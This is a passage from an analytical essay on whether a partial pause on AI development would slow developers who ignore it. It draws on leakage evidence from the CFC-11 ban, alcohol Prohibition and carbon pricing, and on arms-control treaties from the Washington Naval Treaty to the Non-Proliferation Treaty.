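Grace discusses at length an objection from Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI, that pressure for slower progress mostly affects the United States and its more careful companies, so reckless developers would build advanced AI first. The mechanisms above partly support this objection, because stigma has the most influence on people who already have doubts, and domestic rules apply to companies in the countries that pass them. An obstacle can therefore slow the whole field while slowing careful developers most. Grace argues that regulators don't need to understand AI to slow it down, since obstructing things is easier than improving them. That may be true, but rules written without that understanding are unlikely to put the heaviest burden on the most dangerous projects.

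Grace argues that finishing first may be worth less than it appears. In one of her models, a developer chooses between safety and speed while its rival puts everything into speed. Unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and a developer that concentrates fully on safety gives up its 50 percent chance of winning. In the model, it should still do so because half of its safety work carries over to the rival. The result depends heavily on that fraction, which Grace assumes, and a rival that ignores safety research would get nothing from it.

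Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI, doubts that incomplete restraint buys enough time. In passages from 2022 that Grace quotes, he guesses that if the AI labs DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He also expects five other actors to be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can. In his view, chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. His estimates still imply that restraint causes some delay, so he and Grace mainly disagree about how much good a year or two would do. Grace thinks safety research, public opinion or relations between countries could improve a lot in that time. Carlsmith agrees that limited or temporary success can make a significant difference, though he worries about hold-outs and secret violations.

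Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects attempts at regulation to fail and to turn AI researchers against the people who propose them. Grace replies that the researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that many share the concern. Both points can be true, since a researcher may worry about AI in general and still resent a rule that stops her own project.

Grace is right that a restriction can slow some developers without stopping all of them. Her essay gives weaker support for how much it slows them, because it measures none of these effects and many of its examples are technologies that few people were trying hard to build. The ratings below are therefore judgements. They can't be added together, because the effects vary by violator. One that has to buy its chips in secret is slowed by both scarcity and the need for concealment, while one that openly refuses to comply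 and has its own chip supply largely avoids both.

| Mechanism | Condition it needs | Likely strength for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer ideas to copy | The violator relies on the developers that stop, and their staff don't join it | Strong for a dependent follower, weak between near-equal labs; fades once a follower's own AI systems can do the research |
| The cost of hiding | The violator fears exposure | Moderate for secret projects and nil for open hold-outs; much weaker with automated research |
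| Scarcer and dearer inputs | Suppliers comply, and the violator has no large stock or good substitute | Potentially the strongest, though slow to take effect; stronger still with automated research |
| Less money to be made | The violator needs investors or customers in countries that enforce the rule, and expects the rule to last | Moderate for new entrants, weak for governments and rich companies; can reverse when competitors stop |
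| Stigma and career risk | The violator needs skilled people who care about the disapproval | Weak to moderate, and mostly felt by the more careful developers; weaker with automated research |

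## How much of a ban's effect do violators cancel?

Nobody has measured how much a restriction slows AI developers who ignore it. For some bans on goods and limits on emissions, however, researchers have estimated how much of the effect violators or outsiders cancelled. The usual measure is leakage, the increase in activity elsewhere divided by the reduction among those who obey the rule. What remains is

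net cut = direct cut × (1 − leakage)

Suppose a group of countries cuts its emissions by 200 tonnes a year, and emissions elsewhere rise by 30 tonnes as a result. Leakage is then 15 percent, and the net cut is 170 tonnes. Leakage above 100 percent would mean the rule had increased total emissions, and negative leakage would mean outsiders had cut back too. The formula also works for cheating, with the violators' output in place of the outsiders' increase.

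### CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. It carries chlorine into the upper atmosphere, where the chlorine destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required all countries to stop producing CFCs by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam still releases the gas, but emissions should have kept falling as the gas left in the foam ran out.

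In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka, Dutton and colleagues measured the air at remote sites. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2017. Changes in the upper atmosphere, which slowly breaks the gas down, could have caused the same slowdown, so the researchers looked for other signs of new emissions. They found that the difference in concentration between the Northern Hemisphere, where most emissions originate, and the Southern Hemisphere had grown by half. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air rich in other industrial gases from eastern Asia also contained more CFC-11, which it had not done before 2013.

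Emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002 to 2012 to 67,000 in 2014 to 2016, according to a simple model of the atmosphere, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of this rise. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. The researchers concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

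Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise to eastern China. That is about 5,000 to 8,000 tonnes a year, using the 13,000-tonne estimate. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had already investigated Chinese foam factories in 2018, where illegal use of the gas was widespread, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Chinese inspectors found much less of the gas than the air measurements implied, but a press release on the science news service idw describes arrests, seizures and the demolition of production plants.

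Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) found in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes in a single year, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the cheating began. The drop came before the pandemic, so a weaker economy doesn't explain it. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 percent of the decline, with a wide margin of error, which suggests that producers elsewhere had stopped as well.

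CFC-11 emissions fell from a peak of about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to 54,000 in the 2000s, a cut of 296,000. Montzka and colleagues estimate that between 2014 and 2018 emissions were 17,000 to 37,000 tonnes a year higher than they would have been without new production, which would mean violators cancelled about 6 to 12 percent of the cut. The rise itself was 13,000 tonnes, or about 4 percent of the cut, but this understates the violators' effect because emissions would otherwise have kept falling after 2012.

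Measured emissions leave out gas that has not escaped yet. Most of the new CFC-11 probably went into foam, which releases it over decades, so the violators must have produced far more than they emitted. The 2021 paper puts unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, or 7 to 29 percent of peak emissions. If the decline since 2018 lasts, this production will still eventually add less than 2.5 percent to chlorine in the atmosphere.

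All these percentages compare the violation with the fall since the late 1980s, which may differ from the treaty's effect. The violators cancelled a larger share of that effect than these figures if manufacturers would have given up some CFCs anyway, and a smaller share if use would have kept growing. The ban survived what CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, called its first known substantive violation. It probably helped that foam makers could switch to other gases, so few had much reason to cheat.

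### Alcohol Prohibition

The American ban on making and selling alcoholic drinks, in force from 1920 to 1933, did not have this advantage, because people who wanted a drink rarely wanted a substitute. Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimate that consumption first fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then rose to 60 or 70 percent within several years. If perfect compliance would have meant no drinking at all, violators cancelled about 30 percent of the ban's potential effect at first and 60 or 70 percent later. Illegal suppliers presumably needed time to build their business, so a ban's early results can be a poor guide to its later ones.

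Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel inferred consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime, all of which are flawed measures. Many researchers use deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking. The liver partly recovers when people stop drinking, so deaths fall soon after consumption does. But heavy drinking can take years or decades to cause the disease, so deaths respond slowly when consumption rises again. Cirrhosis figures would therefore show the initial fall clearly but understate the recovery. Arrests for drunkenness respond faster, but they also depend on how strictly the police enforce the law. Neither measure is much use for estimating how many people drank an occasional beer.

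A more basic objection is that drinking may have fallen for other reasons. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, report that cirrhosis was already declining before 1920, perhaps partly because of earlier federal measures, and that state bans had very little effect on it. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, tried to control for other influences on drinking and concluded that national Prohibition had only a modest effect and may even have increased consumption. In the formula, an increase would mean leakage of more than 100 percent.

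Miron suggests three possible explanations. Drinkers may have cared little about price, the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or prices may not have risen much because bootleggers avoided taxes and regulations cheaply. He finds some support for the last explanation. But *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites price increases of more than 700 percent for beer and 270 percent for spirits. These figures come from the economist Irving Fisher, who used them to argue that Prohibition was working. Miron regards price data for the period as unavailable, and a few price quotes from one side of the debate can't settle how much prices rose.

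Under the alcohol ban, sellers and drinkers moved from beer to spirits because beer is bulky for the alcohol it contains and therefore harder to hide. According to the Cato paper, people drank more spirits than before the ban. A ban can thus reduce an activity overall while increasing the part that is easiest to hide, which may also be the most harmful.

Prohibition is weak evidence for any particular figure for how much of a ban's effect violators cancel. Drinking was probably well below its earlier level in the first years, but some estimates attribute a good deal of that decline to the ban, while others suggest the ban increased drinking. Miron contributed to estimates at both ends of that range.

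### Carbon leakage

Climate policy provides much more data. When some countries charge companies for carbon emissions, emissions elsewhere can rise even though nobody breaks a rule. Steel and cement makers in the regulated countries lose sales to foreign competitors or build their next factory abroad. The regulated countries also burn less coal, oil and gas, so world prices fall and other countries burn more.

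Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates of leakage, the share of a policy's emissions cuts offset by increases elsewhere, from 25 modelling studies. Most estimates lay between 5 and 25 percent, and the average was 14 percent for policies with no protection against leakage. These were all predictions, and Branger and Quirion noted that studies of actual outcomes had so far found no evidence of leakage.

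*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) has since reviewed both kinds of study for systems in which companies buy and sell permits to emit. Two papers from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have also estimated leakage from records of trade and production. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) covered manufacturing in 49 countries, and *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* covered cement and steel plants.

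| Source | Evidence | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Branger and Quirion | Models of climate policies | Mostly 5 to 25 percent, average 14 |
| Chen and colleagues | Models of emissions trading | −8 to 90 percent, average 27 |
| Hemmerlé and colleagues | Trade and emissions data, manufacturing | Median about 3 percent, average 14 |
| *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* | Plant and trade data, cement and steel | About 13 percent |

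These figures cover different industries and policies, so their agreement around 14 percent is partly a coincidence. The gap between the median and the average in the manufacturing data is more informative, because it reflects how unevenly leakage is spread. Most combinations of country and industry have very little leakage, while a few, especially those involving metals or small economies that trade a lot, have a great deal.

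Chen and colleagues combined studies of actual trade flows and found no statistically significant leakage. But most of those studies cover years in which the European Union gave vulnerable industries free permits, which left companies with less reason to move, just as members of a shallow treaty have little reason to cheat. The clearest measured effect was that companies under European and Chinese schemes invested more in places without them, even though the Chinese pilot schemes charged only about $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Leakage from electricity generation seems to be high where power crosses borders easily. One modelling study that Chen and colleagues cite puts leakage from California's scheme at 45 percent.

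Wider participation reduces leakage, though researchers disagree about how much. Branger and Quirion find that extending a policy from Europe to most rich countries and China, which raises its coverage from 15 to 71 percent of world emissions, lowers leakage by about 7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues find a drop of nearly 5 points for every additional 10 percent of world emissions covered, which is more than three times as steep. The effect also depends on which countries join. In another model that Chen and colleagues cite, the leakage that European policy causes through lost competitiveness falls from 28 percent to 3 percent if China takes part, because much of the displaced production would otherwise go there.

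Leakage also rises when buyers can switch easily between domestic and foreign goods, and falls when governments tax imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Branger and Quirion find that such a tax lowers leakage by about 6 percentage points. The tax can't eliminate leakage, because it doesn't stop fuel from getting cheaper in countries outside the policy. Leakage can be negative if cleaner technology spreads abroad. Hemmerlé and colleagues find that carbon prices push emissions abroad, whereas support for new technology tends to reduce leakage.

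### Can a pause on AI expect the same partial credit?

In all three cases, the harm depends on a total amount. Every tonne of CFC-11 kept out of the air helps the ozone layer a little, even if violators emit more elsewhere, so a ban that loses 12 percent of its effect to violations still delivers the other 88 percent. When a technology is dangerous as soon as anyone has it, a pause has no such partial benefit if the fastest developer carries on.

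Suppose ten developers each have a tenth of the world's AI compute, and a pause stops nine of them, a direct cut of 90 percent. If leakage is 14 percent because the tenth developer buys some of the chips the others would have used, the net cut is 90 × 0.86, or about 77 percent. That would be a major success in climate policy. But the tenth developer now has 22.6 percent of the original compute instead of 10. Its research goes about 1.5 times as fast under Gan's square-root rule, so a dangerous system that was two years away is now 16 months away.

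This example leaves out what the tenth developer used to learn from the other nine. If more than about a third of its progress depended on their work, losing that help would outweigh the extra chips, and the pause would still cause some delay. Leakage of 14 percent could therefore accompany either a delay or an acceleration, depending on who gets the displaced chips and how much that developer relied on the others.

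A partly observed ban reduces accidents roughly in proportion to the training it prevents, provided that each training run carries a small, separate risk of an accident and the remaining developer is no more careless than those who stopped. Under those conditions, 77 percent less training means roughly 77 percent fewer accidents.

The causes of leakage probably apply to AI better than the percentages do. A pause that left out the developer best placed to absorb staff, chips and customers would have the same problem as European climate policy without China. AI may also resemble electricity more than cement, because customers can use a model over the internet from almost anywhere. Closing markets to products made in violation of the pause would work roughly like an import tax, but it would do little to stop outsiders from buying chips that had become cheaper or getting them from smugglers.

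Violations of an AI pause might also be harder to repair than violations of the CFC ban. CFC-11 emissions began to rise after 2012, the first paper reporting the rise appeared in May 2018, and emissions were back to their old level in 2019. The ozone layer could withstand several years of violations because the damage built up slowly and most of it was still avoidable when they stopped. A developer that secretly trained a dangerous model over a similar period would still have it after inspectors shut the data centre, and so would anyone who had copied it.

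## Did arms treaties with cheats and non-members slow weapons programmes?

Weapons are a harder test of a pause than insulating foam or beer, because a government that gives up a weapon may later face a rival that kept it. Each side therefore has reason to cheat and to suspect the others. Governments have still tried to limit warships, biological weapons, nuclear tests and the number of nuclear states. The results range from a gap of almost two decades in battleship building to a secret Soviet biological weapons programme that grew for years after the government had promised not to have one.

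### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922, the treaty's five parties agreed to stop competing in battleships and battle cruisers, the largest and most expensive weapons of the time. They scrapped many old ships and cancelled most of those under construction. With a few exceptions, they would start no new ships of these types for ten years, and later ones could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches in calibre. A 1930 treaty signed in London extended this pause to the end of 1936.

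Every great naval power joined, but several cheated or came close to it. Besides the overweight American carriers and the Japanese cruiser that Downs and colleagues describe, Italy misreported the weight of its ships and Britain exploited a loophole. American designers kept their battleships legal by getting more out of each permitted ton.

Even so, the pause in battleship building held. The United States commissioned no new battleship between 1923 and 1941, and Japan none between 1921 and 1941. Britain completed two in 1927, which the treaty allowed, and then no more until 1940. Countries cheated on how much their ships weighed, but none tried to build an extra battleship in secret, which would have been difficult because the work takes years and needs a very large dockyard.

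The competition moved to ships that the treaty limited less strictly. It capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each, but their number was unlimited until 1930, so navies built many of roughly that size. It limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers but let the United States and Japan finish some large hulls as carriers that they would otherwise have had to scrap. The treaty may therefore have brought forward the large carrier, which later replaced the battleship as the most important ship of the Pacific war.

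Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Britain began building two battleships the next day. In November 1937, Japan began building the Yamato, which weighed nearly twice as much as the treaty had allowed.

Japan's plans from before the treaty give some idea of what would have happened without it. The navy wanted eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, and the last four ships were to carry 18-inch guns and enter service in the late 1920s. The first battleship with guns that size, the Yamato, entered service in December 1941. If the navy would otherwise have kept to its schedule, the treaty delayed this weapon by more than a decade.

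The true delay was probably shorter, because governments were short of money after the First World War. Congress was reluctant to pay for the American programme, Japan might never have finished its fleet, and the Depression would have stopped some ships a few years later. But shipyards had already started many of the cancelled ships, and it seems unlikely that, without the treaty, three rival navies would have built almost no new battleships for so long.

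### Did the delayed ships come back all at once?

A pause loses some of its value if the delayed work happens quickly once the pause ends. An *overhang* is a stock of inputs that builds up during a pause and allows faster progress afterwards. For example, engineers can keep improving engines and steel while a treaty stops anyone from building battleships.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for such rebounds in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The graphs came from two collections, one with 135 entries, mostly on costs and production, and one with 21 historical case studies. He looked for steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then unusually fast growth back to the old trend, driven by inputs that had improved during the pause.

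Only the land speed record came close to returning to its old trend. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't really resume until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and drivers using jet-powered cars raised the record very quickly for two years, but it soon stalled again. Optical cables and particle accelerators also had slow periods followed by rapid growth, but Heninger excluded them because the slow periods came from technical difficulties within the field.

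He suggests several reasons why rebounds are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled people leave a field that might stay restricted, and suppliers have less reason to improve an input once a major customer stops buying it. The loss of suppliers certainly affected navies. By the time Britain rearmed in the late 1930s, it had so little capacity left to make armour plate that it ordered some from Czechoslovakia.

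Readers of the study disagreed with Heninger. One asked why he summarised his answer as "No" after finding an example. Another proposed the Washington treaty as a much better example, because aircraft had improved enormously while navies were building few ships. The United States entered the Second World War with seven fleet carriers and one small escort carrier. Counting each escort carrier as 30 percent of a fleet carrier, this reader calculated that the US carrier force had grown more than eightfold by 1945.

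Heninger then examined the total tonnage of each country's navy. The figures seemed to show a rebound in the American fleet, and perhaps the Italian one, but not in those of the other great powers. He later decided the figures were too poor to use, because they mixed warships with support vessels and he knew of no data set for the period that was accurate even to within a factor of two. The best answer probably came from another reader, who said that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war.

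We can't tell from naval figures whether the treaty produced an overhang, because the war affected them so much. Aircraft improved a great deal, but the treaty never restricted them, and navies had carriers to test them on throughout the period. The reader who proposed the example also accepted that a rebound would not cancel the delay. Progress can be faster after a pause than before it and still leave a technology behind where it would have been without the pause.

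### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Members may still work with dangerous organisms for peaceful or protective purposes. A laboratory that does this work can also develop weapons, and the convention provides no inspectors to check whether it does.

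The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian research but worked largely on weapons. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s but peaked in the 1980s, after Moscow had signed the convention, when it employed perhaps 60,000 people at dozens of sites. In 1979 an accident at a military site in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments knew little about the programme's scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, after about 20 years of violations.

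The convention also had smaller violators. South Africa began a programme in the early 1980s, after it had joined. Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified, built up its own programme during the same decade. Israel has never signed the convention.

Most of the countries that complied with the Biological Weapons Convention had ended their programmes before it existed. Britain gave up its offensive programme in the 1950s. When President Nixon ended the American one in 1969, his officials saw little military use for biological weapons because the country already had nuclear ones. The convention therefore did little to end either programme. It probably made them harder to revive, because a later government would have had to break the treaty or leave it. No government now openly has a biological weapons programme.

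It is difficult to know what Moscow would have done without the convention. The programme might have grown anyway, because Soviet biologists were urging their leaders to exploit advances in genetics. Many people who worked in it said later that they had assumed the Americans were secretly doing the same, which was a reason to continue, and nothing in the convention could reassure them. Any Soviet leader who believed that the Americans had stopped would also have had a reason to continue, because he would have seen a chance of a monopoly.

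Biological weapons are the strongest historical case for the view that a ban can favour countries that cheat. In the 1960s both superpowers had large programmes. By 1980 only the Soviet Union did, and its programme was far larger than the American one had ever been. The Soviet Union never paused, and total work on biological weapons probably rose.

Soviet cheating harmed the United States less than one might expect. Secrecy made the Soviet programme inefficient, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found, and American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A country that gave up a decisive weapon and had nothing else to deter the cheat would be in much greater danger.

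### Limits on nuclear testing

In November 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspections. They also went on making warheads, and the American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961. American laboratories ran nuclear experiments that they considered too small to count as tests. France, which had made no such commitment, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

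The promises to stop testing weakened at the end of 1959, when President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume, though it would give notice first. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 with a long series of tests that it must have prepared in advance. The series included the most powerful bomb ever exploded. The United States was less ready. It held some underground tests that autumn but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until the following April. President Kennedy concluded that he should not offer another moratorium without inspections.

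The rush of testing that followed the moratorium looks more like an overhang than anything in Heninger's collections does. There were no tests in 1959, three in 1960, 71 in 1961 and 178 in 1962, more than in any other year. That averages 63 a year over the four years, compared with 55 in 1957 and 116 in 1958, when governments hurried to test before the pause began. The moratorium postponed much testing but may have prevented very little. Tension over Berlin also contributed to the rush, so some of the extra tests might have happened anyway.

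Negotiators then got stuck on inspections. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said that Moscow had accepted inspections in principle and that the two sides were now arguing over whether to allow seven or three. That summer they gave up on a complete ban. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but left underground tests legal.

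France and China refused to join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974, and China, which exploded its first bomb in 1964, did so until 1980. The nuclear powers that did join kept testing underground. More than two-thirds of all nuclear tests took place after the treaty. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which was one of its main purposes, but it did little to slow the development of weapons.

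The treaty may have helped limit the size of bombs, because very large ones are impractical to test underground. No country has since exploded one as large as the Soviet bomb of 1961. But missiles were also becoming more accurate, so armed forces had less use for huge warheads and might have lost interest in them even without a treaty.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also covers underground tests. It has never come into force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that 179 states are now parties, but nine of the 44 are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (Kommersant, 2026) puts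 the number missing at eight, because it still counts Russia's ratification of 2000.

Yet nuclear testing has almost stopped. According to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), governments carried out more than 2,000 tests before the test ban treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen since, six of them in North Korea. The rate fell from about 40 tests a year to less than one every two years.

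The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't have caused all of the decline in testing. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, when the end of the Cold War had removed much of the pressure to develop new weapons. Both countries had also learned enough to maintain their arsenals with computer simulations and smaller experiments. India and Pakistan refused to sign the treaty and tested in 1998, but have not tested since. They may have learned what they needed, but they also faced sanctions and condemnation for doing what almost every other country had given up. This suggests that a norm can restrain even governments that reject the treaty behind it.

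The pause in testing probably also preserves an American advantage, because the United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only 45. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that specialists expect that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use their own tests to catch up on nuclear knowledge. But China can still enlarge its arsenal without new tests, and is doing so quickly.

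In October 2025, President Trump said that the United States would resume testing. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, promised in February 2026 to test on an "equal basis" with China and Russia. Yeaw accused China of a small secret test on 22 June 2020, which China denies. The treaty's monitoring organisation detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion and no unusual activity in satellite images of the Chinese test site.

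The organisation's monitors can detect only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. Yeaw argues that smaller tests still teach the nuclear powers something, and that a treaty whose monitors can't detect them gives only the appearance of restraint. Cheating below this limit could well be useful, but it would not replace full-scale tests of a new design. A more immediate danger is that the accusation of cheating could lead countries to resume testing. AP reports that Russia has promised not to resume testing unless the United States does so first. At the end of August 2026, testing had not resumed, and UN officials were still warning against it.

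### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and requires all other members to do without nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear facilities. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons. Iraq, Libya and North Korea joined and cheated. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no other country has withdrawn and no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections.

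Nuclear weapons have spread slowly since then. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* counts only two states that built a bomb in the late Cold War. Between the end of the Cold War and 2014, one country acquired nuclear weapons and another gave them up. Nine states have them today, and *Durable institution under fire?* attributes this low number partly to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

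Supporters of the treaty often compare today's nine nuclear powers with the much higher numbers people had expected. At his news conference in March 1963, Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25.

The gap between Kennedy's forecasts and the present number of nuclear-armed states is a poor measure of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved. *Is the NPT unraveling?* cites his 1960 prediction that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Only five had tested a bomb by then, and the treaty did not yet exist, so either something else was holding governments back or the forecast was too high. Kennedy also had reasons to stress the danger, since he was running for president in 1960 and arguing for a test ban in 1963.

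Some statistical studies compare members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with non-members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 studies, of which six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Less proliferation among members doesn't by itself show that the treaty worked, because a government that doesn't want the bomb loses little by joining.

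The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They matched members of the treaty with non-members that were very similar in a given year, including in their estimated likelihood of ratifying it, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated probability of doing so was 6.65 percent a year for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

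Among 100 comparable countries, this would mean six or seven pursuing nuclear weapons in a typical year outside the treaty and about one inside it. If the whole difference is due to the treaty, membership reduces the probability of pursuing them by 83 percent. But these figures cover attempts to get nuclear weapons, many of which fail, so we can't work out from them how many nuclear states there would be without the treaty.

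CSIS considers this the most credible estimate so far but doubts that any statistical method can fully solve the problem. Governments that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide it, so two countries that look alike in the data may have quite different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that these differences would have to be large to reverse their result, but smaller ones could still make the treaty look more effective than it is.

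Comparing members with non-members may also understate the treaty's effect. If the treaty keeps a country's neighbours from building the bomb, the country has less reason to build one itself, even if it never joins. The comparison leaves out this benefit because both groups receive it.

Membership can also restrain governments that did not choose it. CSIS describes a country that joins a treaty and later comes under leaders who want the bomb. The new leaders could leave the treaty or expel the inspectors, but either step would alert powerful countries that might impose sanctions or attack. A treaty can therefore slow a programme that starts long after ratification, if the members watch one another and respond.

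### Did export controls keep the number down?

The treaty works alongside controls on nuclear technology. In 1960, before the treaty existed, American officials tried to persuade allied governments to keep research on gas centrifuges secret and to control exports. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium, which can then be used in power stations or bombs. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission knew that secrecy might not work but thought it was "worth trying".

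*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that export controls do much less than governments believe. R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who had advised the State Department, examined the history of centrifuge programmes and previously secret British and American government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could now develop basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled imports.

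Kemp told MIT News in a *3 Questions* interview that he had studied 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations. He found that technology had once been a real barrier but gradually stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and existing controls would not have stopped them. Most of these countries, including Italy and Sweden, never built nuclear weapons. Kemp thinks they held back because they valued their economic and security ties, faced no serious threat, or saw restraint as part of being a responsible country.

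Kemp's argument is compatible with Fuhrmann and Lupu's, because they estimate the effect of membership as a whole, while he is sceptical about one way of enforcing it. A treaty can change what governments want even if it can't prevent them from getting the equipment. But if Kemp is right, the small number of nuclear states is weak evidence that a technology can be kept scarce for decades. The controls may have slowed programmes while the engineering was still difficult, and after that the delay depended mostly on governments choosing to stop.

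He may underrate the remaining obstacles. He accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of weak institutions, and that controls can make such weaknesses worse. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, gives these weaknesses much more weight. Countries passed sensitive nuclear technology to others at least 14 times between 1958 and 2002, but the recipients often gained little because they lacked the experience and organisation to use it.

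Montgomery's main example is the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues that the network slowed the programmes it supplied because the plans were incomplete and unsuited to the buyers, although most accounts say that Khan made nuclear weapons spread faster. Because the programmes shared a supplier, intelligence agencies also learned what to look for, which helped them expose or sabotage several programmes at once. North Korea did better than the others, but it had used a different method for its first bomb.

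This suggests that violators can be slow even when they find a supplier. But part of the delay came from what the buyers obtained, so this evidence does not show that export controls worked as intended.

### What the cases have in common

The limits held best where violations were hard to hide. A shipyard can't conceal a battleship for long, and monitors can detect any large nuclear explosion, but the Soviet Union hid most of its biological weapons work for nearly 20 years. Even where violations were easy to detect, governments could turn to weapons and tests that the limits didn't cover. They built cruisers and carriers instead of battleships, made more warheads during the first test moratorium, and tested underground after 1963.

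The estimates in the last column of the table are judgements.

| Agreement | Who stayed out or cheated | What slowed or stopped | What continued | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 to 1936 | No major power stayed out; Japan, Italy and the United States exceeded weight limits | New battleships, for most of two decades | Cruisers, carriers and aircraft | Delay of years, perhaps more than a decade for the largest battleships |
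| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale; South Africa and Iraq also had programmes | Little that had not already ended, though revival became harder | Soviet work, which expanded | Little or no delay at the frontier; an advantage for the main cheat |
| Test moratorium, 1958 to 1961 | France stayed out; the Soviet Union resumed first | Almost all tests, for nearly three years | Warhead production and preparations for new tests | Short delay, then a rush |
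| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | France and China stayed out | Members' tests above ground | Underground testing | Much less fallout, little delay in weapons development |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Nine required ratifications missing; allegations of small secret tests | Nearly all nuclear explosions | Simulations and the growth of some arsenals | Probably substantial, but hard to separate from the end of the Cold War |
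| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970 | India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out; Iraq, Libya and North Korea cheated | Attempts by members to get nuclear weapons | The programmes of outsiders and the existing powers | Probably fewer nuclear states, by an unknown number |

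## Did research moratoria that bound only some scientists slow the work?

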